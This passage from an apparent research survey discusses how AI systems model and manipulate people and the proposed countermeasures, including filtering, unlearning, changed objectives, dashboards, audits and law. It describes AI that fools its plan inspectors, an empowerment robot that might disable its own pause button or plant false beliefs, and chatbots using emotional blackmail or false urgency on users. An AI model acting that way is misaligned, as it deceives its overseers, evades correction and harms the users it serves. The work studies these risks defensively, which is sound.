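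Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" to keep the benefits while limiting the harm. A model could freely adapt its tone, length and level of difficulty to each person. On sensitive or value-laden subjects, it would need safeguards, including a way for people to see and correct what it had learned about them. Facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. These limits apply mainly to how a model uses information about a person, and it is hard to limit what the model learns. Gârbacea also warns that a system can infer political views, health problems and financial difficulties from apparently harmless preferences about style. A model that had learned only how someone likes to be spoken to might therefore have enough information to find their weaknesses.

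## The case for AI that does not model people in detail

Gorman and Armstrong want an AI to know what people value and as little else about them as possible. A rival proposal would keep the AI from forming any detailed model of people or their values. Such an AI might still design materials or prove theorems, but it would be bad at manipulating people.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, called one version of this idea a "behaviorist genie". A *genie* here is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a behaviorist genie as one whose designers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might treat pedestrians as weights that move at walking speed when designing a footbridge, for example.

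Several of the dangers people fear from AI depend on it having a good model of minds. For example, an AI can hardly plan to trick its programmers without some idea of what they would notice. But an AI that understood only matter and machines could still make world-changing discoveries.

The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person. Arbital points out that these include attempts to model anything people partly affect, which covers most things outside a laboratory. Even the load on the footbridge depends on how many people choose to cross it. Human monitors could approve each new topic, but they could not keep up if the AI proposed one every second. The AI would also need to understand its programmers' instructions, so the designers might let it model what the programmers intend, but not in enough detail to manipulate them.

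A critic who commented on the Arbital page doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The critic also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people. A flaw like that would suggest something deeply wrong with the AI, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely only on keeping an AI ignorant of people. It is a weaker objection to using that ignorance as one safeguard among several, since developers who cannot tell whether an AI is aligned still benefit from limiting what it can do to them.

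### Inspecting the transit plan

Kumar and Garrabrant made a more detailed argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" mainly to mean a model of how people judge things, such as a program that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. People can approve of things they would not want on reflection, because some things look better than they are.

In one example, an advanced AI designs a public transport system for a new city. The developers are not certain the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from an invented city, and then on data from stranger ones. The plans look sensible and come with arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

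Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's plans more if it had no model of human judgement. If an AI knows about transport but not about the inspectors who review its plans, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If the AI also knows what the inspectors like, the plan may look good only because it matches their preferences.

Suppose that half of the AI's plans are good, and that inspectors approve 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 plans they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so an approved plan is good 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the AI learns what the inspectors look for, and its bad plans become so convincing that the inspectors approve 90 per cent of those too. They approve 45 good plans and 45 bad ones, so an approved plan is good only half the time. The AI's transport plans are no worse than before, but approval no longer makes a plan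 more likely to be good.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student who studies past papers instead of the subject gets a mark that partly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge. Li and Yin's manipulated explanations, described earlier, had a similar effect on a small scale. A program had adjusted them using a model of people's decisions, and people trusted them as much as ordinary ones.

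An AI without a model of humans can still end up fooling its inspectors. When the inspectors find a flaw, the developers change the AI and try again until a plan passes. This selects for versions of the AI whose flaws the inspectors miss. If only 5 plans in 100 were good, the original inspectors would approve 4.5 good plans and 9.5 bad ones on average, so only about a third of the approved plans would be good. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem, but think it is much milder when developers make occasional revisions than when the AI itself searches for whatever people will approve.

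### How close modelling is to manipulating

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that an AI with the wrong goals because of a bug will do less damage if it lacks the knowledge to deceive the people who could correct it. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change to a system that models people well could produce one that manipulates them.

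They also worry that a sign error could make an AI that had learned human values pursue the opposite of those values, and that outsiders could extort the AI by making threats against them. In their view, a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and predicting people might give rise to a part of the AI with its own goals.

One commenter called the claim about closeness magical thinking. They imagined a police data scientist who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so the detectives can concentrate on those. The commenter argued that nobody would call this model dangerously close to a program for committing the perfect crime.

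The police model is harmless in this respect because it only sorts cases. It doesn't estimate what would happen if a criminal acted differently, and no program uses it to search for the best crime. The network that Dezfouli's team trained on people's choices was much closer to manipulation, because the researchers only had to train a second program against it to make a tool for steering people. They did this deliberately, so their experiment does not show that such a change is likely to happen by accident.

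Garrabrant has since explained closeness differently. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant says the main problem is telling modelling and manipulation apart. Garrabrant thinks that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to recognise whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but has almost no hope that they could recognise whether an AI thinking about people means to manipulate them.

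The purpose of an online shop's AI can be similarly unclear. If it calculates how a shopper will react to a "last one left" notice, it may be checking that the notice is clear or looking for the most alarming wording. Much of the calculation would be the same either way. A ban on all modelling of people would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would not have to judge the calculation's purpose.

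### Keeping the models secret

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss 29 areas of AI research and the harm each might do. They regard models of human thinking as useful but open to abuse. Someone with a detailed enough model of a person could work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief. An AI with such models might manipulate a whole society. An AI that could deceive only a few people might still trick its developers into releasing it too early.

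Some safety measures need models of individual behaviour, though. A self-driving car about to hand control back to its driver has to allow for how quickly the driver can react. Critch and Krueger also describe an assistant who realises that a busy manager has missed the last line of an email and tells her to read it again. An AI could not do this without some model of her attention.

They add that publishing detailed models of people would spoil a possible safety test. An independent institute could test whether a new AI system was dangerous by using such models to simulate how people would respond to it. If the system's developers had the same models, they could train it to pass the test without making it safe.

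Their concern resembles the one about the transit inspectors, but it supports keeping human models secret rather than not building them. The institute would then know things about people that nobody else knew, so somebody would have to supervise it. Secrecy is also harder now than in 2020. For example, anyone can build twins of the people in Twin-2K-500, although an institute could still collect data on other people and keep it private.

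### Physics, marketing and human oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to use an AI well if it doesn't model people. Somebody would have to turn a vague wish, such as a good transport system, into an exact specification, and people tend to leave out things they care about. If the specification mentioned only average travel time, the AI might close every stop that few people use. An AI with a model of what people want could fill such gaps.

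An AI also picks up information about people from its tasks. An AI working on a transport system needs some information about its users, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

Shah thinks that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task. Marketing requires modelling people, whereas a good deal of physics doesn't. Shah therefore favours directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which requires no new technique.

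However, Shah objects that excluding human models would also exclude much of human oversight. If people review an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, and developers train the AI on those reviews, the AI will learn what reviewers approve of, and so will learn about people. Shah guessed that for a physics AI, such reviews might increase the amount of information about people tenfold (a number he admitted he made up), while for a marketing AI they would make almost no difference.

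Garrabrant replied that an AI whose reasoning nobody reviews may develop strange ways of thinking that people can't follow, while one that learns from reviews may become impossible to oversee for the reason he had given earlier. He thought AI without human models had only a small chance of doing enough to make the future safe, but he wanted researchers to explore it because so few had. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

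An AI's ignorance of people might also be temporary. Another commenter argued that if designers switched off an AI's ability to manipulate people, an AI with a general ability to learn could reacquire it, much as it might learn to repair an unfamiliar machine. It would have a reason to, because influencing people helps with almost any goal. Shah made a similar point about AI far more intelligent than people, which might seek more resources, study the humans who control those resources, and learn quickly. So ignorance offers the most protection when an AI is narrow or only moderately capable, and has no access to information about people.

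### Models trained on human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers have since trained the leading systems on human text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, researchers came to see *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want, as a by-product of large-scale training on language. The ability was uneven, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored close to chance on deliberately difficult stories about people's beliefs.

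A developer who wants an AI without detailed knowledge of people could train it on something other than human writing. Protein language models, for example, learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They have no information about anyone's weaknesses, but they can be dangerous in other ways. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which is about removing knowledge that could be misused, mentions Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Further training on those genomes improved some of the abilities that worried the developers. If a scientist uses a chatbot to operate a protein model, the combined system again includes a model of people.

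Developers can also filter human text before training on it, which works well for narrow subjects. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. A list of keywords flagged about 8 per cent of the documents, and in one version a second program checked some of these and put the harmless ones back. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no visible loss elsewhere. The models also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge through further training on up to 300 million *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

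Later experiments made filtering more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, learning about medicine then took 7,000 times as much computing power. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that made a model worse at medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, theirs needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model that had only been filtered.

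Knowledge about people would be much harder to filter out, because it is spread across more than 8 per cent of documents. Novels, news reports, product reviews and forum arguments all contain evidence of how people behave, and none of these experiments tried to remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did filter out a fairly broad subject, discussion of AI, for models that were also trained on artificial text showing AI in a positive light. Filtering improved the results only marginally beyond the gains from the positive text, too little, according to the paper, to justify the complexity or the risk of losing useful data. A developer could perhaps remove sales manuals and research on cognitive biases, but a model might still learn the same tactics from fiction.

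O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. This seriously limits filtering as a way to prevent models of individuals, because a digital twin usually gets its information about a person from the prompt. To prevent them, filtering would have to remove the general knowledge that lets a language model make sense of an interview or a purchase history, which is spread through everything people write.

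### Forgetting one person

Removing information about particular people is a more modest aim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers removed sensitive personal identifiers from all the data used for its initial training. This can protect people's privacy, but it does not reduce the model's knowledge of people in general.

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training, but may only hide it. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested three unlearning methods on language models that had information about people in technology, tennis and acting. They gave the model one fact about a person, without the name, and asked it to choose another fact about the same person from a list.

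One of the models, Qwen3-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. After unlearning, it still chose correctly 58 to 69 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. For well-known people, the supposedly forgotten name appeared in its reasoning in more than 74 per cent of cases. For obscure people, the name never appeared, but the model still got 60 to 90 per cent of the answers right. Llama-3-8B, which does not write out its reasoning, forgot more, but its accuracy on a control set also fell from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent, so the methods had damaged its memory generally.

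*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) proposes suppressing the pattern of internal activity linked to a person, because stopping a model from giving certain answers can leave some information about the person inside it. Even perfect unlearning would do little about the power in this report's earlier examples, where a shop or platform gives the model the person's history. Unlearning would help most with public figures, whom a model can learn about from its training data.

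### Persuasion without working out the other mind

The proposal assumes that an AI with a poorer model of people would have less influence over them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the facts about them, and the target knew only some. If the target learned everything, it would choose a proposal the persuader did not want. To win reliably, the persuader had to reveal two facts and hold back others, chosen according to what the target valued and already knew.

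In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. The persuader could see the target's values and knowledge in some cases and had to ask about them in others. In the second experiment, people played the target, using values the researchers had assigned them. The table compares human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Target | Target's values and knowledge | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
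|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person | Hidden | 51% | 34% |

When o3 had to find out what the program valued, it did no better than chance. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked more questions and revealed only 2.5. This weakness hardly mattered against human targets. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see the target's values and knowledge, but even when it couldn't, it succeeded about half the time. A third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs, found a similar pattern.

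Moore and colleagues suggest that human targets either responded to rhetoric or volunteered information that the program would have withheld. The second experiment included only 43 games in which o3 had to persuade a person whose values were hidden. The results suggest that an AI can persuade people without being good at working out what a particular person thinks. But o3 had learned a great deal about people in general from its training data, so the results don't show that an AI with no knowledge of people could do the same.

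An AI that controls what people see may need even less information about them. The experiment that moved Google's results down the page redirected clicks without any information about who was searching.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. A behaviorist genie has less intelligence in one area, the modelling of people. The paper's proposed design, Scientist AI, keeps its intelligence, including the ability to explain and predict human behaviour, but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities.

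Predictions can also influence people, as election forecasts do. To avoid this, Scientist AI could answer as if describing a world in which it did not exist or had no effect. This would remove the incentive to choose forecasts that make themselves come true.

This approach sacrifices much less usefulness than a ban on human models, but it relies on users not to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could supply the goal the designers left out by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve it, and then carrying out the answers. They suggest having Scientist AI estimate the harm each answer could do and withhold answers above a set level of risk.

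A shop could ask Scientist AI which customers would buy a coat after seeing a "last one left" notice. To decide whether to answer, the AI would have to estimate how many of those customers would be worse off for buying it, which it could not do from their past purchases alone.

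## Technical ways to limit the modelling and steering of users

A shop that uses AI to steer a shopper needs data about the shopper, a model that turns the data into predictions, and an objective that rewards acting on those predictions. Researchers have tried to interrupt steering at each of these points and to detect it in finished systems. Most restrict the data the model receives, show users what it has inferred, or change what it is rewarded for. Few try to remove the model's general knowledge of people.

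### Sending and storing less

*Data minimisation* means collecting or sending only the data a task needs. *Rescriber* (2024) describes a tool that uses a small language model to find personal details in a message to a chatbot and suggest what the user could take out before sending it. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) automates the choice of whether to keep each detail, make it vaguer or delete it. Its method tries the versions that disclose least first and checks whether the chatbot's answers are still good enough. A message such as "I'm a nurse in Ohio with two small children and need a warm coat for under $150" could become "I need a warm coat for under $150".

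The price limit can't be removed because the chatbot needs it to help, but it is also what a seller most needs to set an individual price. Minimisation works best against uses of data unrelated to the task. It is much weaker when the task and the steering depend on the same facts, as is common in shopping. Personal records also contain repeated information. In the interview study described earlier, deleting 80 per cent of the transcript lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

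If the record of a person's behaviour stays on their own phone, a shop can't copy it, sell it or lose it to thieves. With a method called federated learning, phones can help train a shared model without uploading their records, by sending back only adjustments to the model.

Storing the shopper's history on the phone doesn't prevent steering, though. The shop could send two versions of its page, one with the "last one left" notice and one without, along with a small program that reads the history and displays whichever version is more likely to make a sale. The program could do this without the history ever leaving the phone.

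### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced *differential privacy* in 2006 as a limit on how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

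If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely.

Suppose a shop asks its customers whether they have ever bought something because of a "last one left" notice. Each customer gives the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The shop can't be sure of any one customer's true answer. But if the true answer is yes for 60 per cent of them, about 55 per cent will say yes (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), and the shop can use the known probabilities to work back to the 60 per cent.

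The shop now knows that the notice works on most people, and it can use this knowledge on a customer who was never in the survey. Dwork and Aaron Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may respond to the study by raising a smoker's premiums, whether or not that smoker was in it. This does not breach differential privacy, because the smoker's own data made almost no difference to the finding.

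To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers cap how far any one person's data can move the model at each step and add random noise. An outsider who examines the finished model can then learn very little about whether a given person was in the training set. A strict guarantee also rules out fitting a separate model to one shopper's record, because that model would have to be much the same for any shopper.

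However, the guarantee covers only the training data. Platforms such as Pinterest use one shared model and give it a person's history for each prediction. In the notation π(action | situation, history), differential privacy hides whose data the platform used to estimate π, but the person's history is still an input. Removing one shopper from training data on ten million would hardly change the model, but adding to that shopper's history that they once saw the same notice stay up for a week could lower the model's estimate from 0.6 to 0.25.

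A shop could apply the same limit to the history it uses when choosing which page to show. With ε at 0.1, it could show the notice to a shopper who panics at most 10.5 per cent more often than to one who ignores it, for example on 54 per cent of visits instead of 50. That would nearly end personal targeting, but also most useful personalisation. The shop could still show the notice to everyone.

### Showing users what a chatbot has inferred

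A system that models its users could at least show them the result. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. The user can correct the estimates and have the chatbot answer again.

The interface reads the estimates from inside the network because chatbots' descriptions of how they reached an answer are unreliable. Chen and colleagues generated 13,900 labelled conversations by having language models play users with known characteristics. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) to the end of each conversation and recorded the network's internal numbers at that point. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of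 those numbers, to predict the labels. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations not used in training.

To change an estimate, the interface adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal state. GPT-4 judged that this changed the answers as intended for at least 93 per cent of the test questions on each characteristic. Some effects were hard to foresee. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the user's status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

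Nineteen people then used the interface to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, but they were less accurate for women than for men. A wrong estimate could still explain the chatbot's behaviour, such as when it suggested dresses to a man it had classed as a woman. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings, and one woman was sad to discover that she got better answers when her gender was set to male.

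Most of the participants were students or researchers, so other people might find the interface less useful. A more basic limit is that it shows only what type of person the chatbot classifies the user as. A shopper who learns that a chatbot has classified her as a woman with a degree still doesn't know whether it predicts she will give in to a "last one left" notice. To show that, researchers would need a probe for susceptibility and conversations labelled with how people actually reacted.

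Correcting an estimate also gives the operator better data. Three participants worried that their demographic details might be used for targeted advertising, and a user who fixes a mistake makes such advertising more accurate. The user could enter false details instead, but would then get advice meant for somebody else. The method also requires access to the network's internals, so users of a commercial chatbot can see the display only if its operator provides it.

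Later work mostly examines the chatbot's own state rather than its estimate of the user. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a display of a chatbot's internal traits that helps people judge how its behaviour drifts during a conversation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies probes to deception, sycophancy and awareness that the stakes are high. Such a display might warn someone that a chatbot is flattering them, but it would not show why the flattery might work on them in particular.

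### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more direct warning. Their interface, DISARM, puts a tag under each reply in which a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may influence the user and states the hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows a count of the tactics used over the whole conversation.

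In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to win them over to a harmful belief, for instance by steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them had DISARM, which started after the chatbot's third reply. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how true the belief was on a scale from 0 to 100. People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent.

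DISARM did much better than the pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested, perhaps because it points to a specific phrase and aim. The timing may matter too. When the researchers told both groups at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do, people who had used DISARM still rated the chatbot's advice lower than those who were just learning of the manipulation.

DISARM could label the tactics accurately because the experimenters controlled the chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named its tactic and aim, and the interface read the plan. No one can expect a company that wants to hide its aims to supply such plans. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more than chance would produce, with scores of 0.01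 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The chatbot manipulated everyone in the experiment, so a warning that made people distrust any adviser would have scored just as well. Repeating the experiment with an honest chatbot and some false alarms would show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad. The chatbot also had no profile of the participants, so the study did not test tactics chosen to suit one person's weaknesses. People who saw the labels carried on with the conversation in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent.

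### Taking away the reward for changing people

Warnings don't change the system's objective. In an invented example, a video service earns a point each time a viewer watches what it recommends. The viewer likes documentaries and watches a recommended one with probability 0.6. They watch a recommended talent show with probability 0.2, but after three evenings of talent show recommendations they get hooked, and from then on the probability is 0.9.

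Over ten evenings, documentaries earn 10 × 0.6 = 6 points and talent shows earn 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.9 = 6.9 points, so the service scores higher by changing the viewer's taste than by catering to it. A system that considers only the next evening would choose a documentary, but one that plans ten evenings ahead would choose the talent shows.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring the same recommendations against three sets of tastes and adding up the scores. The three sets are the tastes the person has at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Carroll's team uses random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

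*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a different rule, the *path-specific objective*, which rewards a system for the effects of its actions except those that come about by changing a *delicate* part of the world. A part is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and its proper state is hard to specify, as may be true of people's tastes and political views. For a recommender system, developers calculate the reward as if the user's taste had developed as it would have under some default, such as random recommendations.

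If the viewer would otherwise have kept the same taste, the two choices score as follows.

| | Documentaries | Talent shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary points | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Sum of three scores (Carroll and colleagues) | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Path-specific score (Farquhar and colleagues) | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Both methods make documentaries the better choice. The first penalises recommendations that suit only the viewer's new taste, even if the viewer is glad to have acquired it, but the second neither rewards nor penalises changing the viewer.

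Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. Similarly, a recommender with such an objective would start suggesting talent shows if the viewer's friends got them hooked.

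### What the new objectives still need

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. A recommender that planned ahead without the penalty scored 7.49 by the users' tastes at the time, but −0.08, or about nothing, by their original tastes. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The penalty therefore reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, enough to matter to a company paid by the click. Recommenders that looked only one step ahead also shifted tastes, though less.

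Both methods need a prediction of how people's tastes would develop under recommendations they have not received. Carroll's team trained a neural network on past choices to predict this. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's total, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. The developer of a safer recommender therefore has to build something close to a policy model of its users, and could later remove the penalty and use the same model to manipulate them.

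Path-specific objectives also fail where people change easily without anyone trying to change them. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated news service, readers became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in their tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show a reader a radicalising article if that article interests them most.

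The coat example shows what a path-specific objective could do about weaknesses that already exist. The developer would treat the shopper's alarm as delicate, so that the shop's AI got no reward from sales caused by alarm. The AI would still gain from showing the notice to the first shopper, for whom it is a reason to stop waiting. With the effect of alarm removed, the second shopper's probability of buying would stay at 0.2, so the AI would gain nothing by showing them the notice, as intended. But the two shoppers behave the same as each other, both with and without the notice, so the developer could not tell from their purchases whether alarm had caused a sale.

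### Maximising human power

An AI could also have the aim of increasing people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many different goals they could achieve, whatever they happen to want:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The sum runs over the goals the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would achieve goal g if they had it. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides between the outcomes whatever the person does, they have log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

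Heitzig and Potham combine these scores across people so that taking away somebody's last yes-or-no choice can't be offset by any gain to a person who already has at least one such choice. They tested a robot with this objective in a small simulated world where a person was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

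The method doesn't use anyone's actual preferences, R, so it avoids the problem of inferring them from behaviour. But the AI does need a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. This model is the planner, p, and it includes assumptions about how rational people are, what habits they have and what they expect of each other. Gorman and Armstrong thought that an AI that knew only p would be the least safe kind, so safety depends on the AI really having the new objective. However, the model could describe people in general, since the method doesn't need data on any one person's goals.

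Wrong assumptions about p could reduce people's freedom. In one example from the 2025 paper, the robot offers fewer options to people it models as less rational, to avoid overwhelming them. By the paper's formula, someone with a rationality score of 2 would get about six options, and someone with a score of 1 would get about two. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more, and might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very helpful.

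Simpler versions are already used to train assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. To identify those parts, it has to predict what the programmer would write. An assistant that empowers its user can also take power from others, for example by booking all the best meeting rooms for one manager. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that bystanders lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of their randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

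### Testing for manipulation

A company can claim to have taken any of these precautions, so outsiders need ways to test the finished system. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios where a user wanted help with a personal problem, a purchase or a similar decision. GPT-4o played the user from a short profile that included psychological weaknesses. After four turns, another copy of GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, faked authority and encouraging dependence. Human raters also scored a sample of the conversations.

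Four of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was among the most capable, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability. The most common strategies were not the most effective. Simulated users gave up more of their independence when a model used emotional blackmail or encouraged dependence than when it gave flattering feedback, which was far more common. Instructions made a difference for some models. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy reduced its emotional blackmail, while GPT-5.4's effect on users hardly changed with its instructions.

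Yue and colleagues note that simulated users may lack the irrationality of real people. The twin studies described earlier give this concern some support, because language models playing particular people made fewer of the usual errors of judgement. A tactic that fails on a user simulated by GPT-4o might therefore still work on a tired human shopper.

CogManip also provides little evidence about whether a model treats people differently. Each scenario has its own user and its own problem, so a difference between two conversations could come from either. Average scores can hide manipulation by a model that has learned from feedback to manipulate only the most susceptible 2 per cent of users. Four turns with a stranger don't show what an assistant would do with months of someone's history. The audit of choice records that George and colleagues proposed follows individuals over time, but it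 requires the platform's logs.

A better test for individual treatment would keep the question the same and change one fact about the user. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they changed only the chatbot's estimate of the user's status, and it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii. An auditor could do the same with signs of loneliness, debt or impulsiveness, either in the conversation or inside the network. The auditor would still have to decide which differences are harmful. For example, someone with little money may welcome a cheaper itinerary, but falsely telling them that there are no direct flights doesn't help them.

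## Laws and company rules on profiling and manipulation

A law can govern whether a firm may build and keep a model of a person, how the firm may use it to steer them, or only what happens when somebody suffers harm. In the European Union, data protection law governs the model itself, and most other rules govern its use. The United States has no general federal law on profiling, and recent American rules mostly cover the use of these models to set individual prices. AI companies' own frameworks deal mainly with manipulation on a very large scale.

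### Holding a model of a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. A policy model of a named customer is therefore a profile. A prediction from a shared model like Pinterest's is also a profile, because the definition covers what a firm does with a person's data, whether or not it stores a separate model of them.

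A firm may profile people only if it has a legal basis, such as their consent. It must also tell them about the profiling, give them a copy of their data if they ask, and use that data only for purposes compatible with its reason for collecting it. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the firm must then stop.

Stricter rules cover data about health, politics, religion and sexuality. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data from which someone could infer such things. This could matter a great deal for digital twins, because a client can ask a twin how the person it models votes, even if that person never mentioned politics.

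Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, made such a decision just by calculating a score, if lenders relied heavily on it. A company that sold banks AI models of individual loan applicants might also be making such decisions. An offer for a coat will seldom affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that most targeted advertising doesn't either, but that it could if the advertiser used knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities.

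The GDPR has little effect on attempts to influence people without using data about them. For example, a pharmacy could test reminders on AI models of other people and send all its patients the most effective one without profiling any of them.

The European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The data protection changes were still under discussion a year later, when Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, told a privacy conference that simplification did not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

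California's privacy law is one of the few American laws that apply to the model itself. It counts inferences about a person's preferences, psychology and behaviour as personal information, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that residents can ask to see them. A shopper there could in principle learn that a shop had labelled her an anxious buyer. It would be harder for her to see a prediction that a neural network calculates but nobody stores.

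Californian legislators also tried to restrict the data such models need. In 2026 they passed a ban on selling people's location, biometric and other sensitive data, but the governor vetoed it as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

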